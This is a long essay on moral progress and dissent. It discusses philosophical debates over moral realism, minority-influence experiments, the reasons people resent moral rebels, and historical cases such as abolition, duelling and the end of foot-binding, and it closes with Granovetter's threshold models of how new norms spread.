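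The third reply is to ask whether people who have lived under both norms would go back. Benjamin Franklin described such a test in a 1753 letter. Native American children whom colonists had brought up often went back for good after a single visit to their relatives. White colonists who had lived among Native Americans as captives until their friends ransomed them often ran away to rejoin their captors. Most colonists believed their own way of life was more advanced, so the test can at least produce a result that the people using it don't want.

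The test has weaknesses too. The members of a cult seldom want to leave, and Prinz would say that converts to any morality feel the same way. Former slaveholders would gladly have restored slavery, while the people they had enslaved would not, so somebody has to decide whose wishes count. After two generations, nobody is left who remembers the old norm. If people abandon a new norm after trying it, that is fairly good evidence against it. Their keeping it is weaker evidence in its favor, because they may only have got used to it.

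Prinz himself allows that abolishing slavery may have been an improvement in nonmoral ways, for example if it increased people's well-being or made society more stable. This may be nearly enough to support the dissent view, because a society that wanted only to be happier and more stable would still have a reason to listen to the people its norms made miserable.

### Does agreement show that a norm is true?

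Huemer uses the history of morality to argue for moral realism. Over several centuries, and faster in the last two, much of the world has moved towards what he calls liberal values, meaning the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. On his figures, the European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery, and most have given women the vote and abolished judicial torture.

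Huemer thinks that non-realists cannot explain this change. It was too quick for natural selection, since racists did not start having fewer children than other people in the 1960s. Culture explains why each child learns the new values, but not why so many cultures changed in the same direction on so many issues. The simplest explanation, in his view, is that liberal values are correct and that people have slowly been discovering this. In each generation, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest. They tend to be intelligent and influential, so they move their society a little closer to the truth, and the next generation starts from there. John Locke, for instance, argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers extended toleration to atheists too.

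Jeroen Hopster replies that the changes were not independent. When fifty pupils get the same answer to a sum, they are probably right if they worked separately, but their agreement means much less if they copied from one another. Countries copied one another's constitutions, pressed one another to change, and negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together. Campaigns for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's arguments. Many countries also became richer and more industrial over the same period, which changed what their people needed from one another. Hopster adds that critics had condemned slavery long before the campaigns that ended it, so the discovery of a moral truth cannot explain the timing.

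Others doubt the data or explain them differently. Nathan Cofnas, a critic whom Sauer and colleagues discuss, thinks liberal norms spread because people like the safety they offer. A blog post, *Testing Moral Progress*, argues that the record shows change but not convergence, since moral opinion may vary as much now as it did thousands of years ago. It also argues that growing wealth predicts the changes better than moral learning does. Sauer accepts that progress has happened and finds the case for moral decline weak, but argues in *Moral Teleology* that moral realism cannot explain that progress.

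Hopster's explanation seems to me the better history. It uses causes that historians can trace, and it also covers reversals, which Huemer has to attribute to episodes of bias. But a norm that societies copied from one another may still be correct. If Hopster is right, convergence gives no special support to realism, but that is no reason to change our view of whether slavery is wrong.

### How often dissenters are right

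The reformers who come to mind are mostly the ones who won, since those who lost are largely forgotten. This makes the familiar examples poor evidence for Huemer's account of how morality improves, which implies that reformers are usually less biased than the people they argue with and that a society would do well to follow them.

Suppose a hundred movements try to change a society's norms, and that twenty of their proposals would be improvements. Half of the good proposals succeed, which makes ten. One in eight of the eighty bad ones also succeeds, which makes another ten. Over the next century, people reverse eight of the bad changes. A schoolchild who reads about the changes that lasted will find ten good ones and two bad ones, and may conclude that reformers are right 83 per cent of the time. The true figure is 20 per cent. She will not hear much about the ten good proposals that failed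 either, so history also hides some of what the society lost by ignoring people. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

Eugenics is one of the reversed changes that people do remember. In the early twentieth century, many leading biologists, university presidents and social reformers thought it enlightened to improve the human race by controlling who had children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and more than thirty American states eventually had one. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had classed as feeble-minded. A witness had judged her baby daughter below normal, but the girl later made her school's honour roll. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Germany's sterilisation of about 400,000 people under a 1933 law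 did much to discredit eugenics.

Supporters of alcohol prohibition also believed they stood for progress. They were responding to real evils, such as men who drank away their wages and beat their wives. Police arrested one of them, Carry Nation, about thirty times for smashing saloons. The United States adopted national prohibition by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. Drinking fell, at least at first, but bootleggers prospered, and many people who had voted for the ban came to think it was worse than the problems it was meant to solve.

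Two of the replies to the circularity objection work well for eugenics and Prohibition. Eugenicists falsely believed that feeble-mindedness was a single inherited trait and that officials could identify it. A critic could have shown that they were wrong without appealing to any modern norm about disability or reproductive rights. Prohibition failed the test of whether converts would return to the old norm, since millions of adults had lived under both rules and chose to go back to legal alcohol.

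The character of the reformers would have been a poor guide to whether their reforms were moral progress. Frances Willard, who led the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, campaigned against alcohol and for women's right to vote with the same sincerity and many of the same followers, but Americans kept women's suffrage and repealed Prohibition. The temperance activist Carry Nation was as brave as the suffragist Lucy Stone and went to jail far more often. After the sterilisation laws passed, the dissenters were the people who opposed them, so protecting dissent helped correct earlier reformers' mistake.

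### Errors that nobody has found yet

It may be possible to estimate whether present-day societies are making moral errors they haven't noticed, even though nobody can list those errors. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that Western society is probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. He means a wrong as serious as death or slavery, with millions of victims and responsibility spread widely through the population.

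His first argument is inductive. Almost every past society practised some form of slavery, conquest, torture or systematic discrimination, and many participants thought they were behaving well. The Romans were proud of having given up human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first not to overlook serious wrongs of its own.

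Although this argument condemns the Romans by present norms, it avoids the circularity objection. If those norms are mistaken and the Romans did nothing wrong, then people today are badly wrong about slavery, which is also a serious moral error. A person can escape the argument by denying that a whole society can be morally mistaken, as some relativists do, but Williams mainly addresses readers who reject that view.

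The second argument is that even if you are confident that each of a society's practices is acceptable, at least one may still be catastrophically wrong. Suppose you consider fifteen practices that might be, such as the way rich countries treat the world's poor or the number of people they imprison, and you are 95 per cent confident that each is acceptable. If the fifteen questions are independent, the probability that all the practices are acceptable is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent, so there is about a 54 per cent chance that at least one is a catastrophe.

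The result depends on how the possible errors are related. If they all rest on one doubtful assumption, so that either all of them are errors or none are, the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent. If no two of them could be errors together, it is 15 × 5, or 75 per cent. Williams notes that some possible errors exclude each other. For example, courts might punish criminals far too harshly or far too leniently, but not both. His list could also be much longer than fifteen items.

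People shouldn't automatically give way to dissenters. A campaigner who says that one of the fifteen practices is a catastrophe still has only a 5 per cent chance of being right, so a legislator who sided with all fifteen campaigners would, on average, be wrong in about fourteen cases. Often she couldn't side with them all anyway. One campaigner wants more military intervention against tyrants and another wants none, and Williams thinks questions like this have no morally safe answer. When caution requires little sacrifice, a person can sometimes guard against a single possible error, as someone unsure about the moral status of animals does by giving up meat, but nobody can guard against every possible error in this way.

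A society can make errors easier to discover and correct. It gives up much less by listening to fifteen campaigners than by obeying them, and each campaigner has to make the case with evidence and argument. Williams recommends research, better exchange between experts and the public, savings to pay for a sudden change of policy, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. He criticises the Prohibition amendment for writing the ban into the Constitution instead of giving Congress the power to pass one. Later legislators knew far more about the ban's effects but could not end it without a new amendment.

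Williams goes further and suggests considering less privacy and lower living standards if they would speed up moral discovery. That seems unwise, because he admits that such measures might need reversing one day, and people with less privacy may find it harder to dissent.

### Losing what was gained

A society can also correct an error and then make it again. Buchanan and Powell describe inclusive morality, which gives full moral standing to strangers and foreigners, as a luxury good. They think it becomes widespread and stable only where people have escaped the scarcity, disease and violence of early human life. If those conditions return, or many people believe they have, concern for outsiders may shrink again. *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (Buchanan and Powell, 2016) suggests that this could happen because people can develop either an inclusive or an exclusive morality,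 and signs of threat from other groups while they are growing up push them towards the exclusive kind.

Huemer objects to explanations of this type on the grounds that aristocrats were the richest and safest people of earlier centuries, yet they were usually the ones doing the oppressing. This objection would be decisive if security were supposed to be sufficient for an inclusive morality, but Buchanan and Powell claim only that it is necessary.

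Torture is a troubling case. In 1902 an American court-martial convicted an army officer of using the "water cure", a form of torture, on a prisoner in the Philippines. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials approved waterboarding, a similar practice, for suspected terrorists, and President Obama forbade it in 2009. The fear of attack fits the general claim about threat but fits the developmental mechanism less well, because most of those officials had grown up in one of the safest and richest countries in history.

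This case also complicates the test of whether converts would go back. Americans went back to legal drinking and, for a time, to torture, but only the first return looks like a lesson from experience. Voters in 1933 had seen thirteen years of Prohibition. The officials who approved waterboarding were frightened and had learned nothing new in favour of torture. When people abandon a reform, it helps to ask whether they have learned something about it or only become afraid. It also matters who is still free to object. As a good norm weakens, the dissenters are the people who still follow it, such as an interrogator who refuses to use a method his colleagues have come to accept.

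## How dissenting minorities change what a majority accepts

An interrogator who refuses to torture prisoners revives the norm against torture only if some of his colleagues change their minds. They outnumber him and lose little by ignoring him. For much of the twentieth century, social psychologists studied how majorities get dissenters to conform. The French psychologist Serge Moscovici objected that this research could not explain how a majority comes to accept anything new.

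### The blue slides

Moscovici's best-known experiment, run with two colleagues in 1969, used a task unrelated to morality. As Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016) describe in *Minority Influence*, groups of six first took a test showing that they all had normal colour vision, then named the colours of a series of slides. All the slides were blue and differed only in brightness. Two of the six were confederates working for the experimenters. In some groups they called every slide green, and in others they called two-thirds of the slides green and the rest blue. A control group had no confederates.

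In 1976 Moscovici and Elisabeth Lage repeated the experiment and added groups in which four confederates faced two participants. These are the shares of participants' answers that were "green":

| Confederates in the group | 1969 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of six, always "green" | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Two of six, sometimes "blue" | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Four of six, always "green" | – | 40.16% |
| Four of six, sometimes "blue" | – | 12.07% |
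| None | 0.25% | 1.22% |

So the minority had a small effect when it was consistent and almost none when it wasn't. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Minority Influence*, 32 per cent of the participants who faced the consistent minority in 1969 said "green" at least once.

Each participant then judged, alone, a series of colours running gradually from clear blue to clear green. People who had heard the consistent minority began to say "green" earlier than the control group did. The consistent majority in 1976 had drawn four times as many green answers in public as the minority, but it had no detectable effect on this private test. Moscovici concluded that people go along with a majority without believing it, but that when a minority disagrees with them and will not give way, they look harder at the thing in dispute. In his account, some then change their minds privately while still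 disagreeing with the minority in public, which he called conversion.

Later experiments undermined the most striking evidence for conversion, which came from a study of afterimages. Someone who stares at a blue slide and then at a white screen sees a yellowish afterimage, while a green slide leaves a reddish-purple one. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) told participants that a confederate who kept calling a blue slide green belonged either to a large majority or to a small minority. Hardly anyone agreed with the confederate aloud, but in the minority condition the reported afterimages shifted towards reddish purple, as if people had begun to see green. Of two replications published in the same year, one found the shift with majorities as well, and the other found it only among participants who suspected a trick. Robin Martin later noticed that the original slide contained a lot of green light.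 In *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* (1995), he used an unambiguous blue slide and found shifts that fitted a simpler explanation, that an odd answer makes people look harder at the slide whether it comes from a majority or a minority.

Conversion found more support in the wider literature. In 1994 the psychologist Wendy Wood and her colleagues combined the results of 97 experiments on minority influence. Butera and colleagues report that minorities generally affected private and indirect measures more than what people said openly. But majorities changed private opinions too, so Moscovici was wrong to think that they produce only outward compliance.

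Researchers can measure a minority's influence indirectly by asking people about something related to what the minority wants. In a 2008 study, students heard about a minority that wanted to introduce a comprehensive final exam. Some then had to list both good and bad things that might come of meeting this minority. These students did not support the exam more than the others did, but they were more favorable to other changes that would make their course harder. A campaigner who counts only declared supporters could miss this effect.

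As Mill believed, a minority can also help people think better even when it is wrong. Charlan Nemeth and Joel Wachtler (1983) asked groups to find a simple figure hidden inside more complicated ones. Participants who faced a majority tended to copy its answers, while those who faced a minority copied less and found more figures that nobody had pointed out, whether or not the minority's own answers were correct.

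### How a minority should behave

Dissenters who compromise in a consistent way can have more influence than those who only repeat themselves. In a 1974 variation on the slide experiment, confederates who called the bright slides green and the dim ones green-blue, or the reverse, had more influence than confederates who said "green" every time. People could see a principle behind the varied answers, and they thought the confederates who gave them were more confident.

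The Swiss psychologist Gabriel Mugny argued that a minority must stand firm against those in power to be seen as an alternative, but must also persuade ordinary people, who may take that firmness for dogmatism. He gave participants texts by ecologists, antimilitarists and other groups. In some texts, the group declared itself "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme. In others, it was "rather" in favour on some themes. Readers judged both kinds of group equally consistent, but the flexible ones generally won more open agreement. In a few studies, a rigid minority pushed people further away from its position.

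A minority also loses its influence if people can explain its view as a mistake. When Mugny told participants that a line-judging task involved optical illusions, the minority changed nobody's answers, in public or in private. Dissenters in real life risk the same loss of influence when others attribute their opinions to an odd temperament or a strange religion.

It is uncertain how far such results apply to moral norms. People don't have moral convictions about the colour of slides, and nobody risks their job by calling a blue slide green. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) point out in *Self definition defensive processing and influence* that researchers often define minorities as people without special competence or status, whereas many reformers have had powerful allies. Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence*, counted 238 studies published up to 2011 and 33 more by the end of 2020, and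 complained that the field had hardly touched Moscovici's original question about social change. Most studies measured how one person reacted to a message alone. In groups that had to discuss and decide together, minorities often changed what people said openly. Prislin also warns against romanticising minorities, since the Nazi movement began as one.

Moscovici's early theory described how private conversions might produce a new norm. Some members of the majority quietly change their minds and cautiously tell others, and once enough have said so in public, the norm has changed. (How many are enough is a question for the research on forecasting norm change.) The new majority often forgets who first held the view.

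### Why people resent moral dissenters

People may reject a minority's message before thinking about it, because agreeing would associate them with a deviant group. *Multiple roles minority sources persuasion resistance* traces this idea to Moscovici's early work and notes that other psychologists think resistance can be more thoughtful. A moral dissenter provokes a further reaction because the dissent can seem like an accusation. Refusing to eat meat may seem to imply that others are doing wrong at every meal, whereas calling a slide green implies only that they have misread a colour.

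Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez tested how people react to moral dissenters in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008). In one experiment, participants had to pick the most likely burglar from three suspects, and the evidence pointed to the only black man among them. They then read the answers of someone who had refused to choose because the task was racist. Participants who had just accused the black suspect disliked this rebel, but people who had only watched did not. In another experiment, participants who had first written about a trait or value that mattered to them did not reject the rebel, apparently because they felt less need to defend themselves.

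Dissenters can provoke resentment without criticizing anyone. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2012) asked people what words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 per cent gave some negative ones. The more people expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative their words were. In a second study, meat-eaters rated vegetarians lower if they had first imagined how vegetarians would judge them.

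In *Why Moral Progress is Annoying*, the philosophers Westra and Kelly (2024) offer a different explanation. They think people have a norm psychology, a set of mental mechanisms for learning local rules and following them without effort. It makes compliance feel smooth and violations jarring. A traveller abroad is tired by evening because she has had to think about how to order lunch and where to stand on a train. When norms change at home, people who learned the old ones can feel much the same. Westra and Kelly call this feeling affective friction.

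Norm psychology adapts people to whatever rules surround them, fair or unfair, so Westra and Kelly infer that annoyance at a new norm is not evidence against it. They criticise the "eyeroll heuristic", their term for the habit of dismissing a moral demand because it is preachy and irritating. They cite a 1975 newspaper report in which employers told women who complained of sexual harassment that they were prudish and couldn't take a joke. Correcting people can make the annoyance worse. If young people adopt a norm first and mock their elders for breaking it, the elders may start breaking it on purpose to show loyalty to their own side.

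Monin's observers found the rebel's refusal as unexpected as everyone else did, yet they did not mind him, so in that experiment fear of reproach mattered more than unfamiliarity. Friction better explains why someone who approves of a new form of address and feels accused by nobody still finds it a nuisance to remember.

In a discussion in Daily Nous' *Moral Progress & Moral Philosophers*, Adam Piovarchy complained that Westra and Kelly had chosen reforms that succeeded. He argued that if most bad proposals fail because people roll their eyes at them, the habit is worth keeping. Daniel Greco added that many norms, like which side of the road to drive on, solve coordination problems, so changing them is risky even when the new rule is slightly better. He also thought people win credit for proposing novel norms whether or not the norms are any good. Kelly replied that he and Westra expect good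 and bad proposals alike to meet friction, and that this friction should count neither for nor against a proposal.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose again that only twenty proposals in a hundred are improvements. Anyone who hears one has good reason to ask for evidence before adopting it. But if all hundred are equally annoying, her annoyance gives her no further reason for doubt, and the chance that the proposal is an improvement is still 20 per cent. For annoyance to count as evidence against a proposal, Greco would have to show that bad proposals are more annoying than good ones. He suggests that people roll their eyes most at norms that seem too clever, but says he is not confident of this.

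### Whether disruptive protest helps

In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) report six experiments on how protest tactics affect support for a movement. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or vandalised property than when they protested more moderately. This was true of animal rights activists, opponents of Donald Trump and opponents of abortion, and the participants' own politics made little difference. In five of the six experiments, the extreme actions also made people less favourable to the cause itself. Participants thought these actions immoral and stopped identifying with the activists.

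In later work, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a radical group can increase support for a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates look more reasonable beside it. The effect came from the radicals' tactics rather than from more extreme demands. A movement might therefore gain from tactics that make the radicals themselves unpopular, which complicates the earlier advice.

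Evidence from real protests is mixed too. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that counties near nonviolent, black-led protests in the 1960s moved towards the Democrats by about two percentage points, but that violent protests probably pushed white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) compared ballots from before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot and found that local voters became more willing to fund public schools. Riots and protests don't happen at random, so these estimates are less secure than the experimental ones. But they measure votes, while the experiments measure opinions about a group that participants have just read about.

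Protesters can also win without being liked. In 1961, 57 per cent of Americans told Gallup that sit-ins and similar demonstrations would hurt black people's chances of integration in the South. By then the lunch counter in Greensboro had been serving black customers for almost a year, because the store could not afford to keep losing trade. As a result of the sit-in, customers saw black people being served there every day, whatever they thought of the students who had protested.

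### How much moral arguments achieve

Historians and philosophers disagree about how much large moral changes owe to argument, to organised movements, and to economic and technical conditions. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, a review of the philosophical literature by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, found that philosophers writing on the subject agree that rational argument has never brought about such a change by itself. The history of vegetarianism illustrates why. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, a forum post, points out that the Indian emperor Ashoka forbade the slaughter of animals in the third century BC. The argument against killing animals has been available ever since, yet people now raise and kill them on a far larger scale.

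In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May still think reasoning is essential, and they describe three forms of it. In principle reasoning, people apply a general rule to a case. In consistency reasoning, they notice that they treat two similar cases differently and look for a relevant difference. Someone who is horrified by dog fighting but buys factory-farmed pork might say, to explain the difference, that dogs are intelligent, and then learn that pigs are too. In social proof, people treat what others do as evidence of what is right or feasible.

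Experiments support each, though the effects are mostly small. College students who studied an argument against eating factory-farmed meat bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks than students who studied an argument about charity. Customers in a café queue ordered more meatless lunches if they had read that 30 per cent of Americans were *starting* to eat less meat than if they had read that 30 per cent *make an effort* to.

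Kumar and May's best historical case is the change in attitudes to gay people. Unlike race, sexual orientation is usually hidden, and gay people are born into every kind of family. As more of them came out, many straight people discovered that somebody they already loved or admired was gay. They could treat that person as an exception or conclude that there was nothing wrong with gay strangers either. Enough of them drew that conclusion to help change the norm.

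This case does favour reasoning, but the reasoning depended on dissenters. Philosophers had the argument long before, and Jeremy Bentham wrote against punishing sodomy but never dared to publish. People also needed to know someone the argument applied to, such as a sister or colleague, and they found out only because gay people took the risk of telling them they were gay.

Kumar and May also define reasoning so broadly that it can be unconscious, take years and consist of noticing what the neighbours do. They admit that researchers often cannot tell whether someone treats what others do as evidence or merely wants to fit in. If all of this counts as reasoning, few changes of mind could count against their thesis.

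### The British slave trade

The British movement against the slave trade began in 1787, when a small group that included Thomas Clarkson and Granville Sharp founded a society to abolish it. In 1792 alone, Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade. Many households gave up West Indian sugar, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses the movement to abolish slavery to argue that power corrupts moral reasoning. People who can impose their wishes on others come to mistake those wishes for what is right. Even well-meaning opponents of slavery made this mistake. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted to free slaves only gradually because he imagined that they would otherwise form mobs and take revenge, and he thought their masters, who had tortured and raped them, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Anderson argues that the oppressed have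 to take part themselves and make trouble, as enslaved people did when they escaped, broke tools and fought back. In her view, better arguments among the powerful will not correct their bias, because they start to listen only when they can no longer routinely get their way.

In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Tam agrees that the movement mattered but thinks Anderson has misdescribed it. Most of its members were white Britons. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had been slaves, campaigned and wrote influential books, but black abolitionists, whose group called itself the Sons of Africa, were few. Tam also doesn't think the public needed to learn that slavery was wrong. Defenders of the trade in Parliament avoided questions of justice and talked about the economy.

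Tam argues that the obstacle to abolition was a social norm. Britons expected one another to support the nation's glory, which they connected with trade and the sanctity of property, and this expectation outweighed their individual beliefs. The Quakers had opposed slavery for years with little effect, because they appealed to their own religion and lived in a way few others shared. After 1787 the campaigners wrote as Britons addressing Britons. Tam calls this "We"-reasoning, in which members of a group tell one another that a practice betrays what the group stands for. Everyone agreed that Britain stood for freedom, so the campaigners argued that this meant freedom from arbitrary power rather than freedom to trade in anything. They could cite a 1772 case Sharp had supported, in which Lord Mansfield ruled that a master could not force an enslaved man, James Somerset, out of England. Many people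 took the ruling to mean that slavery was foreign to English law.

Tam's account explains why the same cause failed under the Quakers and succeeded later, and it fits Mugny's finding that people discount a minority they can dismiss as peculiar. Her claim that Britons already knew slavery was evil is less certain. She quotes Robert Bisset, who wrote in 1805 that the whole nation had once accepted slavery and that not even the enemies of arbitrary power had questioned its justice. If he was right, many Britons had to learn that slavery was wrong. Telling Britons that they could not prize their own liberty while selling other people is consistency reasoning of the kind Kumar and May describe, although it works only on people who think of themselves as British.

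Anderson's view fits the next stage better. Slavery itself continued in the colonies after 1807. In the winter of 1831–32, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled. The revolt convinced many in London that keeping slavery would mean more bloodshed, and in 1833 Parliament passed the act that ended slavery in most of the empire.

Economic interest poorly explains why Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery as the West Indian colonies declined, but Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament banned it. Tam reports that historians now widely accept that national economic interest was not the reason for the ban.

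### Duelling

In March 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea, who had accused him of deceiving the public about his plans for Catholics. The duke fired wide, and the earl fired into the air and apologised. Duelling was illegal, the churches condemned it, and writers had been calling it absurd for generations. But a gentleman who refused a challenge looked like a coward to other gentlemen, so two men could end up fighting a duel even if both thought duelling foolish.

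Duelling in England ended within about twenty-five years. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that the idea of honour that had kept the practice going changed, though no new argument against duelling had appeared. A duel had shown that both men belonged to a superior class, but it stopped doing so as tradesmen began to fight duels too and newspapers made fun of them. In 1844 the army declared in its rules that an honourable man could apologise for a wrong or accept an apology, so an officer could refuse to fight without disgrace.

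Kumar and May reply that moral arguments, like avocado trees, take years to bear fruit. They may be right, but an argument that had been around for two centuries cannot explain why duelling collapsed in the 1840s rather than the 1740s, so the case favours Appiah's explanation. The old arguments may still have helped, since people could laugh at duellists more easily if they already believed that being a good shot does not prove you told the truth.

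Duelling also shows how much the means of persuasion can differ. British abolitionists deliberately appealed to an idea of honour that their audience shared, whereas linen drapers who challenged one another to duels helped end the practice without anyone having planned it.

### Material conditions and unplanned change

Some philosophers think that both arguments and movements depend on something more basic. Nigel Pleasants holds that moral arguments against slavery became effective only when wage labour offered another way to run an economy. Julia Hermann, in *The Dynamics of Moral Progress* (2019), argues that changes in beliefs and institutions are intertwined, but are driven mainly by changes in people's economic conditions and in what they are in a position to know. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* gives a similar role to institutions, which can keep up pressure for improvement whoever is arguing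 at the time.

Technology can tighten norms as well as relax them. Klenk and colleagues cite Robert Baker's argument that stethoscopes and microscopes helped turn American opinion against abortion in the nineteenth century.

The forum post about Ashoka suggests that the contraceptive pill did more for gay rights than any philosopher. American regulators approved the pill in 1960, a sexual revolution followed, and attitudes to sex in general relaxed. But the timing does not fit this explanation very well. In 1996, thirty-six years after the approval, only 27 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they supported same-sex marriage, compared with 70 per cent in 2021. The pill may have been one condition of the change, but the sharpest rise came when large numbers of gay people were living openly. A commenter on the post argues, more plausibly, that economic circumstances limit which moral ideas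 people can act on, but that ideas still influence what they do within those limits.

Kumar and May would count the availability of an alternative as part of moral reasoning, since a good vegetarian restaurant removes an objection to giving up meat. This is a fair point about individual diners, but moral reasoning does not explain why the restaurant was there, since whoever opened it may only have wanted to make money.

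The philosopher Eric Schliesser uses such considerations to argue against the idea of deliberate norm reform. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, he denies that people often improve society by consciously engineering its norms, and instead credits collective action, prophecy, institutional change and the unintended effects of long patterns of behaviour. A commenter replied that this does not contradict Westra and Kelly, who said only that improving society often means replacing bad norms with better ones, which can happen by accident. The history of duelling supports Schliesser, but the campaign against the slave trade does not, because collective action can still be deliberate when many people take part.

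### Foot-binding in China

The end of foot-binding is the most famous supposed success of deliberate reform. For about a thousand years, Chinese families bent their young daughters' toes under the sole and bandaged them tightly, until the arch broke and the foot stopped growing. The girls were in pain for years, often had infections, and never walked normally. The Manchu emperors banned the practice in the seventeenth century but soon gave up. Tam, following Appiah, says that many parents knew foot-binding was cruel.

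In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained why Chinese families kept binding their daughters' feet. He thought the custom began at the imperial court and spread to lower classes as families tried to marry their daughters to richer men, who took bound feet as a sign of chastity. Once every family expected its sons' brides to have bound feet, no family could stop by itself without ruining its daughter's marriage prospects.

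Suppose a hundred families marry among themselves, and all of them insist that brides have bound feet. A good marriage for a daughter is worth 10 to her parents, and they count the suffering that foot-binding causes her as a loss of 4. Parents who bind get 10 − 4, or 6, and parents who refuse get 0 because their daughter cannot marry well. If a preacher then persuades all hundred families that the suffering is twice as bad as they thought, binding is worth only 2. That is still more than 0, so every family continues the custom even though they have all come to detest it.

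Mackie argues that pledge associations solved this problem. A missionary started the first in Xiamen in the 1870s, and Chinese reformers and foreign residents later founded many more. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise was essential because it ensured that daughters with unbound feet could find husbands. If twenty of the hundred families sign, and have enough sons and daughters for one another, each of the twenty gets the full 10 while the other eighty still get 2. The pledge can therefore work before most families have joined, and it gives the rest a reason to join.

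Mackie's account predicts that footbinding would last for centuries and then end quickly. His evidence came from Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, where the American researcher Sidney Gamble had compared women of different ages. In Mackie's summary, 99 per cent of girls had bound feet in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919.

The figures show how fast foot-binding ended there, but not whether the pledges ended it, because other things were changing in the same years. Reformers such as Kang Youwei told the emperor in 1898 that foreigners ridiculed China for the custom, which is why Appiah treats its end as a matter of national honour. The new republic banned it in 1912. Dorothy Ko, in *Cinderella's Sisters* (2005), describes a slow and uneven decline in which officials inspected women's feet and fined families, sometimes humiliating the women they meant to free.

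Later researchers also questioned the marriage part of the story. Melissa Brown and colleagues (2012) used interviews and surveys covering more than 7,000 rural women and found little sign that those with bound feet married into richer families. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) that mothers bound their daughters' feet to keep them sitting and spinning, because the girls' yarn and cloth helped to support the household. On their account, mothers stopped binding when factories began to sell cheaper yarn and the girls' work lost its value. In *Footbinding as Fashion* (2018), John Shepherd disputes this explanation too, and puts more weight on status and the fear of ridicule.

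Bossen and Gates probably explain why villages gave up foot-binding when they did better than Mackie does, since most villagers never joined an association. But the findings about marriage weaken Mackie's argument less than they first seem to. A mother who no longer needed her daughter's yarn still had to find her a husband. Even if binding never won the daughter a richer husband, the family could be trapped as long as natural feet would keep her from finding an ordinary one. Where nearly all women had bound feet, comparing marriages can't test this well, because there were so few women with natural feet.

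## Why the spread of a new norm is hard to predict

According to Gamble's figures, foot-binding in Tinghsien was declining slowly in 1899. Anyone who extended the trend would have expected 84 per cent of girls there to have bound feet in 1919, but none did. The forecast would have failed because change can speed up or stall with little warning when people's decisions depend on what others do.

### Granovetter's thresholds

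In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gave the standard account of why the spread of a new norm is hard to predict. In his model, each person has a threshold, the share of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a riot. Each rioter's chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so a hothead may start rioting alone, while a respectable citizen joins only when nearly everyone else has. People also look at what others have done when deciding whether to strike, leave a boring lecture or try contraception in a village where it is new. People thinking of breaking a norm do the same, since disapproval is easier to bear when others face it too.

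The model works in rounds. Let r(t) be the share of people who have acted by round t, and F(r) the share whose threshold is at most r. In the next round, everyone with a threshold no higher than r(t) acts, so

r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops when r = F(r), because everyone who is willing to act at that level has already done so.

Granovetter's first example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by somebody with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to follow a single rioter. This replacement reduces the number of rioters from 100 to 1, although it raises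 the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Few real crowds have such evenly spaced thresholds, so Granovetter also tried a normal distribution, or bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 per cent and varied the standard deviation, which measures the thresholds' spread around the average. In a crowd of 100, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about 6 as the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, then jumped to nearly 100 just above that value.

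Suppose 5 per cent of people have acted. If the standard deviation of thresholds is 12, only 4.8 per cent of people have thresholds of 5 per cent or less. That is too few to sustain this level of participation, so the process stops at about 4 per cent. If the standard deviation is 12.3, 5.2 per cent have thresholds that low, and the process continues. It barely gets past 6 per cent, but after that many more people are willing to act, and nearly everyone joins.

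The timing is as hard to predict as the outcome. With a standard deviation of 12.3, the share of people who have acted takes about thirty rounds to reach 10 per cent, then only about six more to reach nearly 100 per cent. After fifteen rounds, the share is about 6 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent in a population with a standard deviation of 12.2, where the change will never spread much further. An observer at that point could easily conclude that the change had stalled in both populations.

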